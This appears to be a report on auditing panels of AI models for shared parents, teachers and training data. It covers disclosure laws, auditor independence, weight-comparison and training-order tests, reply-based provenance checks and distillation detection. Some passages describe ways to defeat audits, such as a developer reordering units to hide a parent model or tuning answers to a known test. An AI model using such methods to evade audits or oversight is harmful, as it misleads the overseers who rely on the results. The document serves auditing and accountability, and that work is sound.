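Scores for single companies overstate what an auditor can learn, because a comparison usually needs answers from both developers. The 13 companies form 78 pairs. Seven companies disclosed their parent and teacher models, so both answers are available for only 21 pairs, or 27%. Only IBM named its licensed sources, so no pair can be compared on them. One developer's answer is enough only when it names the other developer's model, or a parent model that the other developer is already known to have used.

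Two more gaps affect the later tests. None of the 13 companies disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the questions used to evaluate its model. An auditor who tests the official's panel on old trade disputes therefore can't find out from published documents whether its models were trained on the rulings. Every company published a change log, but six, including DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral, published no protocol for naming and retiring versions. Wan and colleagues warn that customers of such companies may struggle to confirm they are using the right version.

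An AI agent can help an auditor search for documents, but it may miss details of how a model was built. Wan and colleagues used one to research the six companies that had submitted no report of their own. On average, the agent found information that the human team had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information that the team had found on 8. But on the indicators about data, computing power and training methods, it added at most one item per company and missed as many as eight. The researchers suggest that these facts sit deep in a few long documents. An auditor investigating a model's origins should therefore read its technical report in full.

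### What the law requires

Since August 2, 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission adopted a template for these summaries on July 24, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted Template for the public summary of training content*. The template gives all providers a uniform format, as the digital-policy project CADE explains in *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data*, so an auditor can compare two panel members' summaries directly.

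The Digital Omnibus, a law of July 8, 2026 that amended the AI Act, postponed some of the Act's other duties. *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53*, a legal commentary from IP and Legal Filings, reports that legislators refused industry requests for more time on the training-data summaries. A panel member already on the market in August 2025 may still lack a summary, because the Act gives such models until August 2, 2027.

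California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on January 1, 2026 and covers systems released since the start of 2022. Developers must post a "high-level summary" covering 12 topics (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). These include the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, when it collected the data, and whether it used synthetic data. A developer can comply without naming the model that generated the synthetic data, and no topic covers the parent model. The law also applies to companies that substantially modify an existing system, including by further training. It exempts defence and national-security systems available only to a federal agency, so an agency buying a panel of such systems must get the information through its contract.

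xAI, which makes the model Grok, sued to block the law. A federal judge refused to suspend it on March 4, 2026, and xAI appealed. The appeals court heard the case on November 18 and had published no decision by November 28, so the duty remains in force for now.

The summaries that OpenAI and xAI posted under this law show how little an auditor can learn from such disclosures. Suppose the official's panel includes a GPT model and Grok. According to Popular AI, OpenAI lists public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and dates the start of its collection to around 2018. xAI's broad groups include public internet data and third-party material. Both models therefore learned from public web pages, which the official could have guessed. The descriptions would fit two nearly identical collections or two that share little beyond the best-known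 websites. OpenAI also describes its systems together, so the official could not use its summary to tell apart the training data of two OpenAI models. The most useful item for an auditor is OpenAI's mention of synthetic data, because it raises the unanswered question of which models wrote that data.

### Four kinds of access

Where documents run out, the auditor has to examine the models themselves, with whatever access the supplier allows.

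| Access | What the auditor can test | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Replies only | Shared errors, given an answer key; many shared channels; traces of a common parent or teacher in the models' habits | Which of several causes produced a resemblance |
| Token probabilities (the probability that a model assigns to each possible next fragment of text) | Finer comparisons of two models' habits; whether a model has probably read a particular text | Texts that the auditor hasn't thought of or can't obtain |
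| Weights | Whether two members descend from the same parent | Which teachers and texts they had in common, if they began from separate weights |
| Training records | Which texts, teachers and raters two members share | How often the members err together, and anything missing from the records |

Developers can release a model's weights without disclosing its records. Anyone can download the weights of the DeepSeek and Meta models in the 2025 index, but of the five items on training data properties, the two companies disclosed only the data's size. An auditor can test whether such a model shares a parent with other panel members without asking permission, but still depends on the developer to learn which commentaries were in its training data.

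In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued that auditors need more than a model's replies, at a time when outside auditors of the leading models had little else. They point out that auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so the results depend heavily on which questions they pick. A developer who knows the test can adjust the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying fault. An auditor who sees only replies also can't separate the model from the filters around it. On a panel, two unrelated models behind similar filters might refuse the same questions and so appear to share an origin.

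Casper and colleagues focused mainly on finding hazards and explaining behaviour in a single system. In a panel audit, replies are good evidence of whether the models make separate errors, because the official will also act on replies. They are much weaker evidence of whether the models have separate weights or training texts. An auditor with only black-box access should therefore describe any finding about origins as an inference.

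Companies have begun to give some evaluators deeper access. In November 2026, OpenAI announced its first assessments by "embedded" outside organisations, which several AI companies had called for. But these evaluators examine risks and safeguards, and a hospital or ministry checking a panel can't assume it will get the same access.

### The case for secrecy, and some compromises

Suppliers have commercial and legal reasons for withholding records. In its complaint against California, xAI called its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Government reported in *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). xAI later told the appeals court that even a partial list of sources could show rivals which data to collect. California's lawyers replied that the law asks only for general descriptions, and that xAI had not identified a specific trade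 secret it would have to publish. Wan and colleagues note that copyright lawsuits also discourage openness about training data, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion.

IBM's full marks on data show that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, but disclosure might still harm OpenAI or Google, whose models compete more directly at the frontier. xAI's objection, however, is to publication, and its rivals would learn nothing from a confidential disclosure to an auditor unless the auditor leaked it.

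The auditor could therefore compare the records privately and publish only the result. Suppose one supplier's training data contains 200,000 documents on trade law, another's contains 150,000, and 120,000 of them are the same. The official would learn that the overlap is 60% of the first collection and 80% of the second, while neither supplier would learn what else the other has. The suppliers don't need to hand over the texts. Each can convert every passage into a hash, a short code computed from the words, and identical passages will produce identical codes. A rival who had the codes could still check whether a collection contained a particular text, so suppliers should give them only to the auditor.

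This method misses the match when one supplier copied a commentary from a website and another scanned it from a book, because a single different character changes the code. The auditor can reduce the problem by having both suppliers strip out formatting and split the texts into short passages. Almost all developers train on public web text, so even an accurate figure will show some overlap between every pair of members, and much of what they share will be true. The overlap is most useful for choosing the texts whose mistakes the auditor will test the panel on.

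A supplier could instead disclose part of its training order, the sequence in which its model saw the texts. Developers usually shuffle the texts, and a model tends to assign slightly higher probabilities to those it saw late in training. If another company's model also assigns higher probabilities to the texts that came late in this random order, common descent is a much better explanation than coincidence. The supplier can disclose the order of public texts only, so it need not reveal a licensed collection. But the auditor needs token probabilities from the second model, or some substitute for them, and the test is of little use for comparing two models trained on the same texts in different orders.

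Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement they call de facto white-box access, in which the auditor can run any procedure on the model but can't copy its weights. They also discuss secure rooms and legal penalties for leaks. Comparing two rivals' weights would need the consent of both, since the procedure has to read both sets.

The least demanding compromise is for each supplier to sign a statement that none of the other named panel members served as a parent or teacher for its model. This reveals almost nothing about how the model was built. But a company that trained on a rival's outputs without permission has a reason to sign anyway, so the auditor should still run whatever tests the available access allows.

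### The auditor's own independence

An auditor with confidential records from five competitors can do real damage by favouring one of them. The official therefore needs to know who pays the auditor, who has employed them and who might employ them next.

AEF-1 is a standard for outside evaluations of AI, consisting of a set of conditions and a checklist. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation groups, published it on December 4, 2025. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, founded and chairs the Forum. Under AEF-1, the company whose system is being evaluated must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator must clearly disclose relevant conflicts of interest. The Forum's later open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), is stricter on some points. It rules out evaluators that are owned or governed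 by a leading AI company, do other significant business with one, or accept payment contingent on their findings. It also calls for evaluators to be open about what access they had.

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman doubts that the Forum's members are independent in the ordinary sense. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes staff and board members who have moved between evaluators, AI companies and the charities that fund the field. People involved in the Forum responded by pointing to AEF-1. A second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, December 3, 2026), found several gaps in that document.

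The checklist includes a question about whether evaluation staff work for the supplier or its direct competitors at the time of the evaluation. It has no question about a job they have just left, a recent consulting contract or an offer under discussion. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman gives the example of an assessment of Anthropic by the evaluation group METR. One evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, but METR correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment because it does not cover job talks. Readers could learn about the talks from the disclosures section of METR's own report, which is Bak-Coleman's source, but not from the checklist answer.

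AEF-1 bars the company under evaluation from controlling its evaluator, but it doesn't bar the company's competitors from doing so. A competitor's shareholding in the evaluator only has to be disclosed. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, took investment from Anthropic in April 2025. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The post also criticises AEF-1's treatment of family ties, of donors with stakes in AI companies, and of evaluators who may go easy on a company to keep their access to it.

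AEF-1's general duty to disclose conflicts could cover many of these cases, if evaluators interpret it broadly. But its ban on control leaves out competitors, and that gap matters more for a panel than for a single model. The ban plausibly applies to all the panel's suppliers, since they are all under evaluation. It would not apply to a sixth company that hopes to replace one of them, and that company would profit if the auditor found that two current members shared a parent. The auditor should therefore declare any ties to the panel's seller, every supplier and any likely replacement, including recent jobs and current job talks.

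Auditors should also list the AI tools they used. The search agent that Wan and colleagues built ran on Anthropic's Claude, and Anthropic was one of the six companies it researched. The team reviewed every item the agent retrieved, which is a reasonable safeguard. If an auditor uses a model from the panel to grade the panel's answers, the grades need at least as much checking.

### Who should choose and pay the auditor

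Disclosure doesn't remove an auditor's incentive to please a client. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a US federal body that would accredit auditors, fund their work through industry fees and assign them to jobs. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing business after a critical report. This would also help with panel audits, because five competing suppliers might be more willing to give their records to an auditor none of them had chosen.

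The fees would be opt-in, however, so a supplier that wanted to hide a parent model could stay out. Even if a neutral body assigns the auditors, an auditor may also hope for a job at one of the companies. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes instead that the leading AI companies pool their money in a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, would help start. This would make assessors less dependent on any one company, but the industry as a whole would still pay them.

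Both schemes are proposals. For now, the official can choose and pay the auditor directly. The official has the most leverage to obtain the records before signing the purchase contract, while the suppliers still want the sale. The contract can require answers to the questionnaire, exact version names, notice before a panel member changes, and confidential access for the official's auditor.

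## Testing whether two models descend from the same parent model

Licences give some suppliers a motive to hide a parent model. Meta requires products that use Llama 3 to display the words "Built with Meta Llama 3", which a company that advertises its own model may not want to do. The official with the import rule therefore needs a way to check what suppliers say about parent models. An auditor gets the strongest evidence from both models' weights and the weakest from their replies alone.

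### Comparing two sets of weights

The most rigorous test works because the order of a model's hidden units is arbitrary. A hidden unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight and passes on a result. Llama 3.1-8B has 14,336 of them in each of its 32 blocks. If units 5 and 900 in one block swap places but keep their incoming and outgoing weights, the next step adds up the same numbers in a different order, so the model's answers stay the same.

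Zhu and colleagues use this to calculate an exact p-value. Training starts from random weights, and the usual training algorithms treat all the units in a block alike, so a training run was just as likely to produce any shuffled copy of model A as A itself. An auditor who suspects that A and B are related can make 99 shuffled copies of A and measure how closely each copy, and A itself, resembles B. If B began from separate weights, A has exactly one chance in 100 of being the closest match. If B descends from A, unit 5 of B is an altered version of unit 5 of A. Only the unshuffled A has its units in the matching positions, so it is the closest match and the p-value is 0.01.

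This reasoning holds whatever texts the models learned from and however B's developer trained B. But with 99 copies the p-value can't fall below 0.01, which is weak evidence for an auditor who compares many pairs. Zhu and colleagues therefore devised a faster version. A program pairs each unit of A with a similar unit of B, one to one, and checks whether the paired units occupy the same positions. For unrelated models the pairing is in random order, so a standard formula gives the p-value without any copies. The program combines the p-values from all the blocks.

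The tests were run on 21 models with the same architecture, meaning the same arrangement of layers and units. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the tests identified all 69. The faster version gave these pairs p-values too small for a computer's usual number format. The tests clearly identified even Llemma as a relative of Llama 2, despite its 750 billion tokens of further training. Names were a poor guide to descent, since version 1.5 of the chat model Vicuna descends from Llama 2 but version 1.1 does not.

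Some of the 69 pairs are two models with a common parent, and others are a parent and its descendant. An auditor can therefore compare two panel members directly, without guessing which parent they might share. The test doesn't show whether one member descends from the other or both descend from a third model, but either would undermine a claim that they have separate origins.

### Altered models and different architectures

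A developer who wants to hide a model's parent can defeat the shuffle test by reordering the model's units after training. This doesn't change the model's answers, but its units no longer line up with the parent's. A low p-value is still sound evidence that the two models are related, but a high one is evidence that they aren't only if nobody has reordered the units. The shuffle test also requires both models to have the same architecture.

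Zhu and colleagues' robust test avoids both problems. In many current models, each hidden unit computes two numbers from its input, a signal and a gate that scales the signal. The auditor runs the same text through both models and pairs up their units twice, once by the gates and once by the signals. If the models are related, the two pairings largely agree, because both match units that come from the same unit in the parent model; otherwise they agree only by chance. A developer can't hide the shared origin by reordering the units, because each gate moves together with its signal.

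On the 141 unrelated pairs, the robust test's results were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would be. On every related pair, the result was practically zero, and it stayed there when the researchers replaced the hidden layer in any one of a Llama 2 descendant's 32 blocks with a retrained one. However, no proof guarantees the rate of false alarms, so an auditor should report the result as strong evidence, not as an exact probability. It is also impossible to list every disguise a developer might try.

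The robust test can also show which parts of one model were reused in another. Meta made Llama 3.2-3B by cutting down Llama 3.1-8B, and the test identified which blocks of the larger model Meta had kept. For older designs without gates, such as GPT-2, the auditor first trains a gated substitute for the relevant layer. The test still detected GPT-2's descendants with this substitute.

### What a pass rules out

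Both tests check only whether the models had separate starting weights. Zhu and colleagues trained two copies of OLMo, an open research model, on the same texts with the same method, varying only the random starting weights and the order of the texts. They ran four versions of their tests at four points in training, and only one of the 16 p-values fell below 0.05, about what chance would produce. The tests correctly treated the models as independent, but both models could have learned the same falsehoods from the texts. A model distilled from another would also count as independent if it had its own starting weights, so this result rules out only one reason to expect shared mistakes.

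### Using one developer's training order

An auditor who can't see a suspect model's weights can instead use training records from the developer of the possible parent. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) developed the test based on training order in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*. It relies on models' tendency to assign slightly higher probabilities to texts they saw late in training. The auditor draws a random sample of passages from the parent's training data and obtains the probability that the suspect model assigns to each. Some passages are easier to predict than others, so the auditor divides each probability by the one that an unrelated reference model assigns, then correlates the results with the passages' positions in the training order. If the developer shuffled the texts at random and the suspect model was developed independently of that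 training run, any correlation is due to chance, and the p-value is exact.

The correlations are tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. Kuditipudi and colleagues applied it to 41 models derived from OLMo and from Pythia, another family of research models with public training data. The p-value was 10⁻⁸ or lower for 25 of the 29 Pythia descendants and below 10⁻⁴ for all 12 OLMo descendants. Three small Pythia descendants gave much weaker results or none at all, including fin-pythia-1.4b, a finance model with a p-value of 0.64. All three had become much worse than their parents at predicting the original training texts. Heavy specialisation can evidently erase these correlations, and an auditor of a financial panel may encounter such a model.

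The test is also more sensitive when the reference model is closely matched to the model being tested. With 20 million tokens, the p-value for one Pythia model was about 10⁻¹⁹ with a nearly identical reference model, 0.008 with Llama 3 as the reference, and 0.21 with no reference. Pythia and OLMo come in closely matched versions that work very well as references. An outside auditor of a commercial model is unlikely to have such a close match and will need more passages to compensate.

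Cost is less of an obstacle, since Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that a typical test costs about $179 at May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini. The auditor doesn't strictly need token probabilities. When the researchers asked an OLMo model to continue 3 million passages and recorded only one word or word fragment for each, the p-value was still 0.00016.

A positive result can have causes other than inherited weights. The original Pythia models of different sizes began from separate weights, but their developers trained them on the same texts in the same order, and the test links all of them to that order. A model trained on the parent's outputs might also carry a trace, though the experiments didn't examine this. Either cause would still give an auditor reason to doubt that two panel members are independent.

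The test also exposed an error in a model's documentation. According to its developers, Pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on a version of the data with duplicates removed. The model's probabilities showed no sign of the order of the texts in that version, but they matched the order in the full version with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰. The researchers concluded that someone had probably mislabelled the model. Scientists often used it to study how training works, so even well-documented, widely used models can have false records.

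### Testing a text alone

Sometimes the official has only a written opinion from an adviser who won't say which model produced it. Kuditipudi and colleagues offer two tests for this situation, both of which require knowing the order in which the suspected model saw its training data.

One test counts the short phrases that a model's text shares with the training data and checks whether more of the matches come from late in training. It requires no retraining but needs an enormous amount of text. With 640,000 tokens from an unmodified Pythia model, the median p-value was still 0.3. It fell to 0.025 at 1.28 million tokens, or roughly a million words. When the model had 10% more training, even 19 million tokens, which is more advice than any ministry will receive on one import rule, lowered the median only to 0.044.

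The other test needs much less text but far more computing. The auditor takes a saved version of the suspected model from near the end of its training and repeats the rest of the training several times with the texts in a new order. If the original model assigns the written opinion an unusually high probability compared with the retrained copies, the opinion probably came from it. In experiments on tiny models trained on children's stories, 320 tokens of text and a repeat of the last 2% of training were enough to reach p-values below 0.001.

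Kuditipudi and colleagues also simulated this test on a full-size model, using three versions of OLMo 2 with 7 billion weights. The versions were trained on the same final 50 billion tokens in different orders. With 640 tokens of text, about the length of a one-page memo, the median p-value was 0.0014, but a quarter of the trials gave values above 0.06. The p-values are approximate, and two retrained copies are a weak basis for comparison.

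These were favourable conditions, because the text came straight from the model under test. In the small-model experiments, the test lost its power after the model was trained further on as little as 1% of the original amount of data, even with 32,000 tokens of text. An auditor who has only an adviser's memo should ask which model wrote it, because a negative result from either test would be very weak evidence about the model's descent.

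### Comparing replies

In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) test whether one model descends from another using only the models' replies. Their program sends the same short, random prompts to the suspect model and a possible parent, and records the next token each produces. It avoids prompts such as "To be or not to", which almost every model would continue the same way. It then calculates the share of prompts for which the two models produce the same token.

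No fixed level of agreement proves descent, so the program also measures how often the suspect model agrees with several control models known not to be its parents. It reports a parent only if the candidate agrees with the suspect significantly more often than every control does, after a correction for multiple testing. It can also compare a list of candidates and pick the closest.

Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on two collections with more than 600 models in total. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90% to 95% of the parents it reported were correct, and it found 80% to 90% of the true relationships. With more prompts, it found more descendants but also produced more false reports, because it began to detect resemblances unrelated to descent. In the larger collection, going from 500 prompts to 2,000 raised the share of relationships found from 56% to 77%, while the share of reports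 that were correct fell from 95% to 92%.

These figures are probably optimistic for a panel. None of the models had more than about 4 billion weights, and none of their developers was trying to avoid detection. In the larger collection, 383 of 531 models were derived from another, so a report of a parent had a good chance of being right to begin with. If few panel members have hidden parents, a larger share of the reports will be false. The control models also have to suit the field. With only four controls picked at random from the larger collection, fewer than 10% of the reports were correct. Two separately trained medical models may agree with each other more than either agrees with a general-purpose control, because both are medical.

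To find out whether two panel members share a parent, the auditor has to trace both of them to it. If the method identifies 85% of descendants and its misses are independent, it will identify both members of a pair only about 72% of the time. It will never identify them if the parent is missing from the list of candidates, which is a serious gap when the parent is a company's unreleased model.

A more basic problem is that models with separate starting weights can behave more alike than a parent and its descendant, as Kuditipudi and colleagues found. Two versions of Pythia-1.4b, trained separately on nearly the same data, agreed on 79.8% of prompts, while a descendant of one of them agreed with its parent on only 77.1%. Nikolić and colleagues' method would have classified the two separate models as related, with a p-value of about 0.00001. This was a harsh test because the prompts came from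 the data on which both models had trained. Zhu and colleagues found the same problem when they compared the probabilities that models assign to the next token. CodeLlama differed more from its parent, Llama 2, than two unrelated models differed from each other.

Such a false report could do harm if it led to a lawsuit over copying. It is still useful in a panel audit, because two models that resemble each other this closely may well have learned from similar texts.

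### South Korea's checks on state-backed models

South Korea had to decide whether a model was truly new when its Ministry of Science and ICT funded a competition to build a national AI model. Entrants had to train their models from scratch. KoreaTechDesk reports that the head of a rival company, Sionic AI, accused the start-up Upstage of adapting GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The accusation was based on a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the two models' LayerNorm weights, which rescale numbers between steps of the calculation. Cosine similarity measures how closely the proportions of two lists of numbers match, and 100% is an exact match.

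The 96.8% similarity is weak evidence of a shared parent, because developers usually start all these weights at 1 and many remain close to a common value. Two unrelated lists of positive numbers would also score about 96.8% if each had a typical spread of 18% around its average. Zhu and colleagues' shuffling can test where the similarity comes from. If it stays at about 96.8% after one list is shuffled, it comes from the general level of the numbers. If it drops sharply, the individual weights match, which would be much harder to explain by coincidence.

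At a public session on January 2, 2026, Upstage showed its training logs and saved versions of the model. Prediction errors in the logs started high and gradually fell, as expected when a model starts from random weights. Upstage also said that only 0.0004% of its model's weights matched GLM's, but this is weak evidence of independent training because further training can change nearly every weight slightly. The saved versions are more useful because an auditor could compare the earliest ones with the suspected parent.

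The ministry announced its decision on January 15. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reports that ten outside specialists had examined the entrants' technical reports and training logs. Upstage passed, but the ministry disqualified Naver Cloud for using ready-made encoders, the components that convert images and sound into numbers a language model can process. SemiAnalysis identifies the encoders as parts of Alibaba's Qwen models.

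In a briefing translated in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026), a ministry official explained that Naver had stated in its own technical report that it used another model's encoder weights unchanged. The reviewers therefore found the reuse by reading the report. The official said the other teams' technical reports confirmed that they had trained their own weights, and mentioned no statistical comparison of weights. This kind of review works well when a developer records what it borrowed and less well when it leaves out a parent model, although complete training logs are harder to fake than a report.

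Naver's defence was that the encoder was a small part of its system and that it had encoders of its own. How much a borrowed encoder matters to a panel depends on the question. Two members that read scanned customs forms through the same encoder may both misread the same figure, but the encoder is not used if the official types the question.

South Korea's standard also serves a different purpose from a panel audit. Kyung-jeon Lee, a professor at Kyung Hee University, told Digital Today that the country should care most about its right to modify and run a model, and less about whether the developer started from scratch. That may be sensible for national independence, but a country can have full control of two models that inherited the same mistakes from one parent.

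The ministry promised to make its criteria more specific in later rounds, with scores that depend on how much of the training a team did itself. By August, three teams remained, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). The ministry expects to choose two finalists in February 2027 (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*).

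### A parent revealed after a leak

Zhu and colleagues could confirm that Mistral's Miqu-70B descends from Llama 2-70B because someone had leaked its weights. If Mistral had offered the model only through a chat service, outsiders would have had to rely on its replies.

Zhu and colleagues also compared Llama 2-70B with Palmyra-Fin-70B, a finance model from the company Writer that has the same architecture. The p-value was 0.54, so they found no sign that Palmyra descends from Llama 2. That result doesn't rule out a different parent. An auditor who has the weights of two panel members should therefore compare them directly, and use lists of possible parents only when direct comparison is impossible.

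### Matching the test to the access

| What the auditor has | Test | What a positive result shows | What a negative result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models' weights, same architecture | Shuffle test | The models have starting weights in common; the p-value is exact | Common texts or teachers; a parent hidden by reordering the units |
| Both models' weights, different architectures or a suspected disguise | Robust test | The models have at least some weights in common; the evidence is strong but has no exact p-value | Common texts or teachers; disguises that nobody has tested |
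| One developer's training order, and the other model's token probabilities or a very large number of its replies | Training-order test | The other model depends on that training run, or on the same order of texts | Descendants that have changed heavily; any other parent |
| One developer's training order and a written text | Phrase matching or retrained copies | The text probably came from that developer's model or a close descendant | Almost any descent, if the model has had much further training or the text is short |
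| Replies only | Comparison with control models | The models are unusually alike, perhaps because of a common parent or similar training texts | Heavily altered descendants; parents missing from the list of candidates |
| A developer's reports and training logs | Expert review | The developer reused parts that it recorded | Reuse that the developer left out of its records |

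## Testing whether models learned from the same teacher or the same texts

The official's five models could all have learned treaty law from one teacher even if every test for a common parent found none. A parent model leaves lasting traces in its descendants' weights, but a teacher passes on only text. Each student adjusts its own weights to imitate that text, so two students need not match internally. The auditor therefore has to look for the teacher's influence in what the students write, although web pages, human raters and later training could also make two models write alike.

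### How often models learn from other models

The best counts come from developers who document their work. Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026), in *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, used the program ModSleuth to trace four well-documented releases: Olmo 3 and DR Tulu from the research institute Ai2, Nemotron 3 Super from NVIDIA, and SmolLM3 from Hugging Face. ModSleuth's AI agent reads a model's papers, data descriptions and code, lists the models and datasets that went into it, then does the same for each of those.

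After a second AI model checked the evidence, 1,654 links remained. Only 28 involved a parent model's weights, while 350 involved generating, filtering or otherwise processing training data, mostly with other models. An audit that looked only for common parents would therefore miss most of the ways these models depend on others.

At least three-quarters of each release's links led outside the developer's own organisation, most often to OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen. Ai2 used a Qwen model to judge some of Olmo 3's answers during training, and NVIDIA scored Nemotron 3 Super's answers with a model built on a larger Qwen model. A judge model can influence which answers another model learns to give even if it writes none of the training text, so a panel of Olmo and Nemotron would share Qwen's influence despite having two American developers.

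Some links are hard to find even in public documents. DR Tulu's main paper names OpenAI models as the source of its training data. An appendix mentions more data from a research tool, whose code calls Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. Adhikesaven and colleagues report that the original developers had not known about several of the dependencies the study found. A supplier may therefore answer the auditor's questionnaire honestly and still be wrong. The counts are also a lower bound, because they include only what developers have published.

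### The accusations against six Chinese companies

Less is known about undisclosed teacher models, and some of that information comes from accusations. On September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies said that the companies broke the US developers' terms of use and hid their requests behind resellers known as "transfer stations", and that the Chinese government was probably aware of this.

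China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations as groundless the next day, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry defended distillation as a common and neutral technique, and said some US companies had disclosed using it on Chinese models. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

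Reuters later reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, describes increasingly sophisticated ways of training Chinese models on American ones' output. This supports the general accusation, but at least one detail of the agencies' account needs explaining. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the teachers of DeepSeek's R1 and V3. The two American models came out months after R1's release in January 2025, so DeepSeek can't have used them to train the original R1, though it could have used them for later versions of V3.

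An auditor can use the agencies' lists as leads without deciding whether anyone broke the rules. OpenRouter's cheaper preset combines Gemini Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi. The NSA, CISA and FBI allege that DeepSeek and Kimi's developer, Moonshot, both trained earlier models on Gemini 2.5. If so, all three models in the preset may share some mistakes. The agencies also list legal specialisation among the abilities that DeepSeek allegedly extracted, which is directly relevant to the treaty question.

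The agencies advised US companies to subtly alter their models' replies to suspected distillers. An auditor who sends thousands of test prompts could look like a distiller, and might then get different replies from those the official gets. Arranging access with the suppliers first is safer.

### Comparing a student with its earlier self

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, identify a teacher by how much a student's predictions have changed. They give the same prompts to several candidate teachers and collect the replies. They then measure how well two models predict each reply: the student, and a reference model, ideally the student as it was before the suspected distillation. The prediction error is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to each token, so a lower figure means a better prediction. Each candidate's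 score is

score = reference model's prediction error − student's prediction error

The candidate with the highest average score is the likeliest teacher.

Suppose the reference model, an earlier version of the student, has an error of 1.3 on candidate A's replies and 0.8 on candidate B's, while the student's errors are 0.9 and 0.7. A is the likelier teacher, because training reduced the error by 0.4 on A's replies and by only 0.1 on B's. Both models predict B's replies better than A's because B's are easier to predict.

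To test the method, the researchers trained four small models on replies from three teachers: Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Each teacher answered two sets of mathematics and reasoning prompts, and training each small model separately on each set of replies produced 24 students. The researchers kept the 19 that had improved with distillation. Using prompts from the set the student had not trained on, the method identified the true teacher of all 19 from four candidates, which were the three teachers and a Google model that had taught none of the students. Without the reference model, choosing the candidate whose replies the student predicted best was right only twice, which is worse than guessing.

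The method also worked on seven publicly released students of DeepSeek-R1, picking R1 from ten candidates every time. But R1 shows its reasoning, and when Rawat and colleagues removed that reasoning and kept only the final answers, the method did not identify R1 as the teacher of any of them. Many commercial models hide their reasoning or show only a summary, so the method may miss their students.

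Picking the best candidate also assumes that the true teacher is on the list. To test whether any candidate taught the student, Rawat and colleagues require the top candidate to beat the runner-up by a set margin on two sets of prompts. This stricter test detected the teacher of 13 of the 19 students. It worked for all 12 students of Qwen and GPT-OSS, which produce long chains of reasoning, but for only one of Llama's seven.

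The researchers then removed the true teacher from the list to see whether the test would wrongly identify another model as the teacher. It never did when they had set the margin using other students of the same teachers. When they set the margin without any students of the true teacher, the test identified a wrong model in 5 of 19 cases. An auditor who doesn't know the teacher may well face that higher risk.

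Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to models whose teachers are unknown. DeepSeek's R1 ranked far ahead of the other candidates as a possible teacher of Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which is consistent with the models' release dates. OpenAI's o1 and an earlier version of QwQ ranked near the top as possible teachers of R1, which also showed traces of o1's tendency to use unusual characters. The researchers call these findings preliminary, partly because the candidates may have learned from one another. OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, helped fund the work and employs one of its authors.

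### Looking for a common teacher on a panel

Rawat and colleagues test one student at a time. For a panel, the auditor can test every member against the same candidate teachers, with the same prompts, and look for a candidate that stands out for more than one member. The candidates should include the other members, since one may have taught another. The results might look like this, with invented scores:

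| Panel member | Candidate X | Candidate Y | Candidate Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Member 2 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Member 3 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Candidate X leads by 0.29 for Member 1 and by 0.24 for Member 2, so X probably taught both. No candidate stands out for Member 3, whose teacher may be missing from the list. The auditor should compare scores within a row, because each member has its own reference model and a score of 0.3 may mean different things for different members.

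The lead an auditor should require is uncertain. Rawat and colleagues found that a margin of 0.067 gave the right yes-or-no answer in 85.5% of tests on their own students, but in only 53.6% of tests on publicly released ones. Before relying on any margin, an auditor should therefore try the procedure on models that are as similar as possible to the panel's members and whose teachers are known.

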